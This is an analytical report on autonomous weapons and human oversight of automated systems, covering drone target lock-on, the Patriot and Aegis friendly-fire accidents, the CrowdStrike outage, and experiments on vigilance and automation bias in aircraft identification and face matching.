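Journalists often treated the report as describing a possible historic first. In 2024, Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* still called the incident the first "potential" use of a fully autonomous modern weapon, but noted that it is difficult to prove no human was involved. The think tank CEPA writes that the panel could offer no evidence for autonomous use. The manufacturer, STM, later said that the Kargu-2 identifies and tracks targets with computer vision but needs an operator to engage them. An engineer who had worked on it told CEPA's author the same in October 2023. Both the company and the engineer had an interest in saying this, and a statement about the design in 2023 may not apply to the software used in Libya in 2020, so the claim remains neither proven nor disproven.

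A wrecked Kargu-2 might not have settled the matter. A weapon that can fly with or without an operator has a radio either way, so finding the radio does not show who was in control. The early V2Us posed the same problem. Investigators can draw a much firmer conclusion when the radio is missing, as at Zaporizhzhia. A powerful onboard computer is weak evidence, because a drone may use it only to navigate. Stored code and images reveal more, and a surviving flight log could show what the software detected and when it locked on.

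A drone that hits its target usually destroys much of its own electronics, so the wrecks that investigators study come disproportionately from drones that missed, crashed or were brought down by air defences. These wrecks are a poor sample for judging how well the software selects targets.

Video can also leave unclear whether the pilot or the software picked a target, because a square around a truck shows only that the software was tracking it. The flight path sometimes helps show which was steering. ZALA Aero, which makes Russia's Lancet munition, has taken credit for strikes on fast Ukrainian sea drones. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such strike told CSIS that the manoeuvres looked more like a human pilot's, although ZALA's technology might suggest that software guided the final approach. However, a Lancet operator has described an AI feature that "takes over and does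 the job" at the end of an attack. The weapon probably allows both human and software control of the final approach, so neither the footage nor the interview can be assumed to describe every Lancet strike.

### Harpy, an older weapon that chooses its own target

Drones that look for targets by themselves are older than the current wave of AI. Israel's Harpy can circle for up to nine hours, searching for radar signals, and dive at a source without supervision. According to CEPA, it attacks only within a holding area and a band of radio frequencies that an operator selected beforehand. CEPA regards it as predictable, and not fully autonomous, because it cannot change those rules or learn. It is still an autonomous weapon system by the definition used here, because no person chooses which radar it attacks.

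The Harpy has an easier task than the Zaporizhzhia drones because it looks for military radar signals, which few civilian objects produce. Appearance doesn't reveal who owns a propane tank or whether a truck is carrying shells or vegetables. The Harpy's operator can exclude many wrong targets by setting which frequencies it looks for, but the weapon may still kill people who live near the radar.

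### Retraining from combat footage

These drones mostly react in flight, and developers change their recognition models between flights, often quickly. Ukrainian companies train small models on small sets of images, partly so that the models can run on cheap chips and partly so that developers can update them when the enemy changes its camouflage or decoys.

Ukraine supplies much of the training data centrally through its Avengers Labs platform, which gives companies access to five million labelled battlefield frames. The military keeps adding more, mostly from its Delta combat information system. The ministry says that Avengers detects 70% of enemy equipment in Delta's video streams and takes 2.2 seconds per item. It does not say how often the software mistakes something else for enemy equipment, which matters more to civilians than the 30% it misses. The 70% figure is also for software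 that analyses video streams, so it may not apply to the smaller models aboard a drone.

Kronshtadt has developed Mushtra-E, a Russian system that automates the whole cycle of collecting and checking images, retraining a model and sending it back to the aircraft. This is still retraining, but releasing the model automatically leaves less opportunity for a person to test it first. It is uncertain whether Russian units use the system, and Kronshtadt has a record of promising more than it delivers.

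There is no good evidence that any of these drones learns in flight. CEPA found none on the battlefield, and in June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, wrote that drones with machine learning still needed people to retrain them for new surroundings. But people retrain the drones so often that the six products that passed in September 2026 may run different software by the time units receive them.

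### Oversight before, during and after the flight

Military units decide for each mission whether to use automatic guidance, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель*, a Russian-language report on the September test. When they use it, the pilot's most important decision is to mark the target. Lock-on now works from about a kilometre away in combat, up from 300 metres, and from up to two kilometres in good conditions. A longer range keeps the drone outside the jammer's reach until it has locked on, but the pilot has to judge a smaller and less distinct image. After lock-on, the pilot can watch the approach and may be able to steer the drone away, but only while the link holds.

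Most of a crew's control over a drone that searches for targets comes from the limits they set on place, time and type of target. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that a Swedish drone that picked and bombed its own target relied on a map that people had drawn. The V2U's battery also limits it to about 40 to 60 km. Such limits protect people only if the drone can locate itself accurately. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that an error on a 200 km flight could turn a drone into a threat to civilians or its own side.

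The attacks in which software did the most are the hardest to review afterwards. A drone without a radio sends back nothing. An FPV pilot's recording stops when the video link fails, so the unit has no footage of the final seconds unless a second drone filmed them.

Some weapons could already choose targets alone, and only policy keeps an operator in charge. Operators can give the ZIR kit's autopilot a mission to find and attack targets within a set zone without communication. According to Charter97's summary, full autonomy is technically possible, although developers insist that a human stays in the loop. Ukraine has military reasons for restraint, since software that misidentifies a vehicle may kill Ukrainian soldiers. Buyers elsewhere also seem to want control. Fortem, an American company whose drones catch other drones in nets, told Undark that its customers wanted a human in the loop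 "without exception".

Jamming creates pressure to drop human approval, because a drone that needs approval can't attack when jamming blocks the signal. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027, NPR reports. If a commander stopped requiring a pilot to mark the target, outsiders might not notice, since the change could be a software setting that leaves the aircraft looking the same. The policy would be easier to check if the drone sent its unit a record of the pilot's mark, but it would have to send the record at lock-on, before jamming cuts the link.

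## Accident investigations into Patriot, Aegis and CrowdStrike

Military boards of inquiry usually have more evidence than investigators do when a drone without a radio hits the wrong building, which may leave little besides wreckage. After an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait in 2003, the Royal Air Force's board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. It also exchanged information with a parallel US Army investigation. The Ministry of Defence published the board's findings in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which lists eight contributory factors.

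### The Tornado and the missing reply

At the start of the Iraq War, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, they had no general role against aircraft. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq and had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. The battery sent the aircraft a coded challenge, a procedure called identification friend or foe (IFF), and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the interceptor hit the Tornado at nearly 18,000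 feet, killing the pilot and navigator.

The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile based on its flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The missing reply was also a poor check on the classification, because the computer had already used it to classify the aircraft.

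Two kinds of IFF could have identified the aircraft. One, Mode 4, is encrypted. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado's had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had successfully tested the Tornado's equipment before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any challenge during the mission. The air force had a procedure for aircraft with broken IFF, but the crew could use it only if they knew about the fault.

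All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, which the battery had not loaded. The board concluded that this made the accident more likely. But if the power failure disabled the Tornado's whole IFF system, loading the code would have made no difference.

The Ministry of Defence describes the battery as "operating autonomously", meaning that the crew had no direct link to their headquarters, not that the weapon fired by itself. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. With a wider picture of the air traffic, they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

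The crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but not how to recognize false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's path changed. A person approved this launch, but the crew had little information beyond the computer's classification.

US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed the rules among the causes of the shootdown.

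### An order to get ready that fired a missile

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest explanation. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied both shootdowns for the Army.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

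Then the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor, a PAC-3, switches on its own seeker as it nears the target, and while searching for the ballistic missile, the seeker found White's aircraft.

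The new precaution had put a human in the loop by requiring an order before any missile could launch. It failed because the order an officer would give to prepare the weapon also released it. Hawley thinks the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. A separate command to fire would have made it much harder to launch a missile by accident.

An operator can also abort a Patriot missile in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so, arguing that he had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias. The crew believed they had fired at a ballistic missile, and Hawley doubts they knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18. The criticism is also hard to reconcile with the training, which had taught crews to trust the system.

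### One enemy missile for every 4,000 friendly flights

The Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole campaign. Its full report is classified, but the public summary gives figures that most accident reports lack. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending and intercepted at least eight. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile Patriot engaged.

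Patriot's error rate depends on whether its two shootdowns of friendly aircraft are measured against sorties or engagements. It shot down one aircraft for every 20,500 friendly sorties, or 0.005%. But if it made eleven engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, 18% of them were mistakes. Two cases are also too few to establish a rate. Even if wars of this size averaged two such shootdowns, about 14% of them would have none.

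The ratio also shows how little a missing IFF reply proves. Suppose an unknown track is 4,000 times as likely to be a friendly aircraft as a missile. Missiles never reply, so if 1% of friendly aircraft also fail to reply, silence raises the odds of a missile 100-fold. The track is still 40 times as likely to be friendly. If 10% fail to reply, it is 400 times as likely. The rest of the evidence has to come from the flight profile, and broad criteria can't provide it because too many aircraft meet them.

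The board writes that Mode 4 "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, but gives no failure rate. The members were puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. They also found that air defence systems shared much less information than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". They judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft.

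People also made mistakes that Patriot did not cause. In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system and fired on it.

### What Hawley found about the crews

Hawley traces the problem to a decision from the 1970s. Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Automatic control made sense there because almost anything arriving would be hostile and missing it would be catastrophic. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft that are hard to tell apart. Its first users had instructions not to use the automatic mode.

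That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The war left the Army confident in the system, and it then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about overreliance on automation, but he could not persuade the people developing the system and its training.

After the 2003 shootdowns, a general asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are bad at this. An operator who mostly watches a screen loses track of the wider situation and needs time to catch up when something goes wrong. He argues that an inadequately trained crew makes an automated weapon fully automatic in practice, even with somebody at the controls. Psychologists have tested some of these effects in experiments.

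A specialist on the Army's investigating team told Hawley that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened. That is only one successful warning, though, and Hawley has an interest in showing that the Army should have listened to him. His diagnosis is more convincing because the British board and the Defense Science Board also criticised how the Army had trained its crews to rely on the software.

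| Problem in 2003 | What changed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| A battery could fire on its own authority | After the second shootdown, the Air Force took over authority for every launch | Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast to wait for permission |
| Crews trusted the computer's classification | Training now includes similar incidents and teaches crews to question the system | Courses are not much longer, and soldiers leave the job before they become fully proficient |
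| Aircrew did not know their IFF had failed | The British commander recommended a live check after take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of failure | In 2004 Britain was still carrying out the recommendations |

The first two rows follow Hawley's account as of 2017. He adds that similar errors still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events did not follow the script and operators faced a situation they had not trained for.

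The Air Force's rule was the strongest safeguard against another friendly-fire accident, but in Hawley's view it practically removed Patriot from the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so the rule did no harm. In a war with many incoming missiles it could lead to deaths, and Hawley accepts that a large salvo calls for a high level of automation. He wants crews to learn when to trust the system and when to question it, which requires more practice on difficult cases than the Army was giving them.

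### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The Vincennes had the Aegis combat system, which can fire automatically. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reconstructs a sequence of events that points to people misreading what they saw, though some accounts present the disaster as a computer killing people by itself.

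In May 1987, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Stark's crew had watched the jet for an hour, but the captain had decided not to engage it. The United States then loosened the rules of engagement for its ships in the region. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior US officer, told Congress that captains who genuinely believed they were under threat were expected "to act aggressively".

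The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airport. Operators in the ship's combat information centre linked the new radar track to the battle and took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter heading straight for them at about 450 knots. The ship reportedly sent several warnings on military and civilian channels. The crew treated the lack of an answer as a further sign of hostile intent, although later reports suggest that the pilot was probably not listening to those channels.

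Aegis gathered and displayed the data, and people aboard the Vincennes interpreted the track, sent warnings, waited for a reply and fired. A weapon firing automatically would not have needed those steps. The mistaken belief that Aegis fired automatically may come from its fully automatic mode, which crews reportedly reserve for defence against cruise missiles.

The captain of the frigate USS Sides, which had the same radar data but did not have Aegis, held fire because the aircraft "simply had not behaved like a combat aircraft". Specialists aboard the Sides recognised the airliner's commercial transponder code at almost the moment the Vincennes launched its missiles. If they had recognised it a little sooner and passed the information on, the crew of the Vincennes would have had a good reason not to fire.

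Bode and Watts argue that "human error" is too simple an explanation, because it diverts attention from how people and automated systems work together. Their criticism is fair, since the operators knew about the aircraft mainly through their equipment. But the comparison with the Sides doesn't show that Aegis misled its crew. The Vincennes was in a gun battle, so its crew had a stronger reason to expect an attack and could have misread an accurate display.

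### Friendly fire in 2024 and 2026

During a Houthi attack in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, the crew of the American cruiser USS Gettysburg made a similar mistake. They shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier they were escorting and narrowly missed another. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* explains that people aboard the cruiser had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. The jet's crew thought the interceptor was chasing a Houthi drone or missile until it turned towards them. Nobody suffered a major injury.

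The Navy's investigation blamed too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the carrier group, poor cohesion, and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, according to Janes. Forceful backup means that sailors speak up when they think a colleague is making a mistake. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that equipment had failed and that training had been rushed. The Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but commanders saw the danger too late to use it. The Navy says it has taken accountability measures.

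In the 2026 war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E jets during an Iranian attack, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that Congressional Research Service data also listed the jets as lost to friendly fire.

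The incident is not yet evidence about automatic weapons, because a pilot may have fired rather than a missile battery on the ground. People familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). CENTCOM did not specify which kind of air defence was involved and declined to comment on the fighters while the investigation continued.

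### How one detection update crashed millions of computers

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent an update that crashed more than 8 million of its customers' Windows computers, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The software failed while reading its own instructions, whereas the Patriot and Aegis accidents involved mistaken targets.

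CrowdStrike's program, Falcon, runs continuously on each computer and looks for signs of an attack. Part of it works inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can block malicious programs before they do damage. An error in software running in the kernel can crash the whole computer, whereas an error in an ordinary program normally crashes only that program. CrowdStrike occasionally releases a new version of Falcon, and between releases it sends out small files of detection rules so that it can respond quickly to new methods of attack.

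These rule files are separate from Falcon's machine-learning models, so the outage was not an AI failure. Sending out new detection rules still counts as retraining under the definition used here.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a version of the program released that February. This version introduced a new type of rule for the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The rule type's definition listed 21 pieces of information to check, but the program supplied only 20.

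This did no harm for five months because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the program never tried to read the missing one. On 19 July the company sent out two new rules, one of which set a specific condition for the 21st field. The next time Windows reported the relevant kind of activity, the program looked for the 21st value, read past the end of its list into memory it was not allowed to access, and crashed the computer.

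Several checks could have caught the mismatch:

| Check | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Building the program | Nothing compared the number of fields defined with the number supplied |
| Development tests | All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| First rules in real use | These also had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Validation of the new rules | The validator assumed that the program would supply 21 values |
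| Reading the rules on customers' computers | The program did not check whether it was reading past the end of the list |

Microsoft's certification programme had not caught the error either, because it tests each version of Falcon with the rule files current at the time. A rule written five months later can make a certified program do something no tester has seen.

CrowdStrike also did not release these files in stages, which would have sent the new rules to a small group of computers first. If the first group had been 0.1% of the computers that crashed, about 8,000 would have failed, and the company could have withdrawn the file before it reached the rest. Staging makes the remaining customers wait longer for protection against a new attack. An hour's delay matters if criminals are already using the attack, but most new rules are probably not that urgent.

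### Recovery and reforms

Falcon starts early in the boot process so that it can catch malicious programs that start before the user's own programs. Because of this early start, a computer could crash again at each restart before it could download a correction, and staff then had to repair it by hand. Machines running Linux or macOS did not use the file and kept working, as CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* confirms.

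CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that by 24 July the number of Windows computers online and running Falcon was more than 97% of what it had been the week before the update, and by 29 July it was about 99%. The company says this number normally varies by about 1% from week to week. The percentages include computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines still offline on 24 July could have been well above 3%.

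CrowdStrike fixed the immediate error within weeks. Its engineers added one check that runs when the program is built and another that stops the program from reading past the end of a list. They also added tests that use a real condition in every field. The company began releasing new rules in stages, pausing after each stage to look for crashes or a surge of false alerts. Customers gained more control over when and where they receive the rules, so a hospital can now update its office computers before the ones on its wards.

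CrowdStrike says this particular failure can no longer happen, which is credible because any one of several fixes would prevent it. The fixes don't rule out a different error in another rule file. CrowdStrike investigated itself, although it hired two outside firms to review the code. Its report describes the technical faults in unusual detail, down to the memory address that caused a crash, but explains much less about why a company that could reach millions of computers at once had not already been releasing these updates in stages.

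Falcon still needs privileged access to Windows to stop attacks. CrowdStrike says it will move functions out of the kernel as Windows allows, but it also says a robust product still needs some of them there. Moving more of the software out of the kernel would limit the damage from a bad update, but it might also make it easier for attackers to evade or disable Falcon.

### Whether a person could have stopped the harm

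| Case | Who could have stopped it | What they lacked | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | The people in command of the Vincennes | The airliner's commercial code | Long enough to send several warnings |
| Tornado, 2003 | The Patriot crew, by waiting | A wider air picture and a working IFF reply | About one minute |
| F/A-18, 2003 | The tactical director, before the order or by aborting the missile | Knowledge that the track was false and that "ready" meant "fire" | Until the launchers were ready, then the missile's flight time |
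| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Engineers, before the release | A test with a real condition in the 21st field | Five months before release, almost none once a computer had the file |

More time would probably have saved the Tornado, because its flight path was about to change. It would not have helped CrowdStrike's engineers, who had five months but no test that exposed the error. Waiting can also be the wrong decision, as it was for the captain of the Stark, who had an hour and lost 37 sailors. In the time available, a person needs information that can show the machine is wrong, such as a call from another ship or a test built on different assumptions. The Patriot crew had only a missing reply, which the computer had already taken into account.

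Accident investigations can't supply failure rates because they leave out the successes. When a Patriot crew correctly ignores a false missile track, nobody investigates. Hawley mentions several reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, but they are anecdotes. CrowdStrike had much better data on its own failure because a crashed computer stops reporting to the company. To get comparable figures for air defences, armed forces would have to record every friendly aircraft that their software classified as a threat, including those nobody fired at.

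## Experiments on the people who supervise automated systems

Experimenters know the right answer in every case, so they can count both the mistakes that people catch and the ones they miss. They distinguish errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, from errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice. People who watch a system that runs by itself mainly risk errors of omission, while people who approve a system's proposals mainly risk errors of commission.

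### Watching for something that rarely happens

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British airmen missed German submarines on their radar screens, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He had people watch a clock hand and report the rare moments when it jumped a double step. The tests lasted more than two hours, and *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive and avoid mistakes.

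Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, that detection had clearly declined after the first half hour. Urging people to pay special attention made no difference, but a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline.

Psychologists still disagree about what causes the decline. Observers may become less able to tell targets from everything else, grow more reluctant to report the targets they notice, or stop looking for a while. *Beyond detection rate* points out that researchers can't separate these explanations using only the share of targets detected. They also need to count false reports, but most observers make so few that the number can barely fall, so growing reluctance can look like a loss of ability.

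In 2021 McCarley and Yamani used a different method and found evidence for all three causes. Other researchers applied that method to a large set of existing data and found lapses of attention but no loss of ability.

People are also more likely to miss targets that are rare. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, people saw a row of six discs every two seconds and reported when one was slightly larger. A larger disc appeared in between 2% and 36% of the displays. People detected a larger share of the targets when targets were more common, but they also made more false reports. An analysis of 30 studies by the psychologist Craig suggests that this happens because people start by expecting too many targets, then cut back their reports until these match how often targets appear. An operator who did this while watching for a fault that occurs once a year would eventually report almost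 nothing.

### Advice on identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones and practised five times with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, they received advice attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

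Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest score had a 20% chance of switching their answer after advice from the AI. The chance peaked at 25% for people with some background and fell to 16% at the highest score. They see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

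The advice was right about half the time, so a switch could correct a mistake as well as create one. Some evidence suggests that experience improved people's judgement as well as making them less likely to switch. Among those who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake instead of creating one rose from around 50% to nearly 70% with more AI background. But the figures for the most experienced people are based on a small group. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly.

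In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could work out the answer, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages are out of a total that includes trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice, the paper's statistical model estimates that cadets switched to it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

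The cadets were already better at the task. They identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52%, barely better than guessing. People who know the answer have less reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

The researchers also report that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. Since the advice was correct in only about half the trials, this would mean that people rejected roughly nine out of ten correct suggestions. The count probably includes trials in which participants had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. If so, it is poor evidence that people distrust algorithms.

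### Face matching after an algorithm's verdict

In standard tests, the average person is wrong 20% to 30% of the time when judging whether two photographs of strangers show the same person. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers in Maryland to rate 12 difficult pairs on a seven-point scale, from certainly different people to certainly the same person. Some volunteers also saw a label presented as the verdict of a computer or another person. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw the label "same" and half saw "different", so the labels gave no information about the correct answer.

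The labels still shifted the ratings by a full step. The effect was the same whether the labels supposedly came from a computer or a person, although the volunteers trusted people less. The volunteers could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones as well as before, but a "same" label made them more willing to call any pair a match. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that algorithms influence people more when masks make the faces harder to compare.

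In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) tested a more realistic system. They told 129 American adults, truthfully, that it was right 92.3% of the time. Each participant saw 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds, said whether they matched, then saw the system's verdict and answered again. The figures for people working alone are derived from the published averages.

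| Viewing time | Correct alone | Correct with the system | Fall in accuracy on pairs the system got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 44% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 45% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 31% |

The system helped people at every speed, but with its help they were still much less accurate than the system alone. They accepted some of its errors and overruled many of its correct verdicts. Going by the published counts, participants who disagreed with the system gave way about half the time when it was right and about 40% of the time when it was wrong, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad. Their confidence in their own answers mattered more, since people who had been guessing switched often and people who had felt certain rarely did.

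The system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the differences in the last column could be due to chance. Participants also couldn't look at the faces again after seeing the verdict. An earlier version of the experiment with easier faces showed the same pattern, but the effects were not statistically significant.

Most face-matching experiments use equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, but few real travellers carry somebody else's passport. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed a quarter of the mismatches when these made up half of all pairs, and nearly half of them when they made up only 10%.

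### Reviewing 1,000 proposals a day

In a hypothetical example with plausible numbers suggested by Papesh and Goldinger's result, a system makes 1,000 proposals a day and a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each, as one Israeli officer said he did with Lavender's names. Reviewing them all takes her 5.6 hours. If 10% of the proposals are wrong and she catches half of those, she misses 50 errors a day.

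The reviewer is still useful, because all 100 errors would have passed without her. But if she also rejects one in twenty of the 900 correct proposals, she blocks 45 of them, nearly as many as the errors she stops.

If developers improve an automated system until only 1% of its proposals are wrong, the person supervising it may catch a smaller share of the errors because they are rarer.

| | 10% wrong, half caught | 1% wrong, half caught | 1% wrong, a quarter caught |
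|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals a day | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Errors that pass | 50 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Review time for each error caught | 7 minutes | 67 minutes | 2.2 hours |

The improved system is safer even with the less alert reviewer, but nearly all the safety now comes from the software. The reviewer catches an error about once every two hours and approves hundreds of sound proposals in between. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

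### Whether human approval gives false assurance

Critics conclude that an approval step can reassure the public and commanders without giving much protection. In the invented example, an official could truthfully say that a person had approved every proposal, even though 50 of them were wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite several scholars, including Bode and Garcia, who warn that badly introduced military systems may turn operators into passive recipients of a machine's output. Hua and colleagues say their results raise questions about how effectively people can oversee face recognition.

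Hua's participants got 34.7% of pairs wrong on their own and 21.1% wrong with the system's help, while the system alone got only 7.7% wrong. These results are a good reason to give people the system's advice, but a weaker reason to rely on people to correct the system.

The comparison with the system alone treats all errors as equally bad, so it isn't enough by itself to justify removing the person. Wrongly rejecting a proposed air strike may delay or stop the attack, whereas wrongly approving one may kill a family. A reviewer who rejects many good proposals to stop a few bad ones can therefore be worth having, even if she lowers overall accuracy. Another reason to keep people involved, according to Howard and colleagues, is that a person can recognise when a situation is unsuitable for automated matching at all.

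### Evidence for the remedies

Experiments provide good support for short breaks. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in detection. Feedback also works in the laboratory, but it requires someone to know the right answer. A supervisor could add test cases with known answers, which would also make targets less rare. This would be easier in a queue of security alerts than on the screen of a live weapon, where the crew might fire at a test case.

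The evidence for training is mixed. The cadets' results are encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues did not randomly assign people to training, so they can't separate the effects of training from those of being the kind of person who enters West Point. Horowitz and Kahn's curve also suggests that a short introduction to the technology could make some people rely on AI more.

Experience on the job does not replace training. Specialist facial examiners reliably outperform novices at face matching, but several studies found that passport officers were no better than untrained people. In one German study, passport officers beat novices, but officers with longer service did worse than those with shorter service.

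Mueller and colleagues tested whether a more informative display helps people compare faces. They showed Londoners 160 pairs of faces, 10% of them mismatches, along with the output of a system that judged every pair correctly. One group of 54 saw a similarity score, while another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved by about the same amount, and nobody got every pair right. But people who saw only the verdict became more inclined to answer "match", which made them more likely to miss an impostor. They also became too confident about pairs on which the system's decision was close.

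The score is therefore useful where missing an impostor is the worse mistake. It did not make people better at telling the faces apart, so officials who use it to catch more impostors would probably also question more honest travellers. In an earlier study by Carragher and Hancock, adding a score to the verdict did not help, but its participants could answer only "same" or "different".

Hua's participants had five times as long to look at the longest viewing time as at the shortest, but their accuracy with the system rose by only about two percentage points. All three viewing times were short, however. An analyst with an hour can find a recent satellite image or telephone a colleague, and the experiment did not test what people can do with new evidence.

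A second check works best if it is independent of the first. In the example with 1,000 proposals, a second reviewer who catches half of the remaining errors cuts them from 50 to 25. If both reviewers find the same errors hard to spot, the second may catch none. In face-matching experiments, people working in pairs did better than individuals, but not as well as they would have if their mistakes had been unrelated. Carragher and Hancock found that people and algorithms also tend to struggle with the same faces.

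Hua and colleagues report that statistically combining separate human and algorithm decisions can give better results than either achieves alone. The person records a judgement before seeing the machine's, and a formula then combines the two. Most militaries and police forces promise a different arrangement, in which one person has the last word.

### From the laboratory to the job

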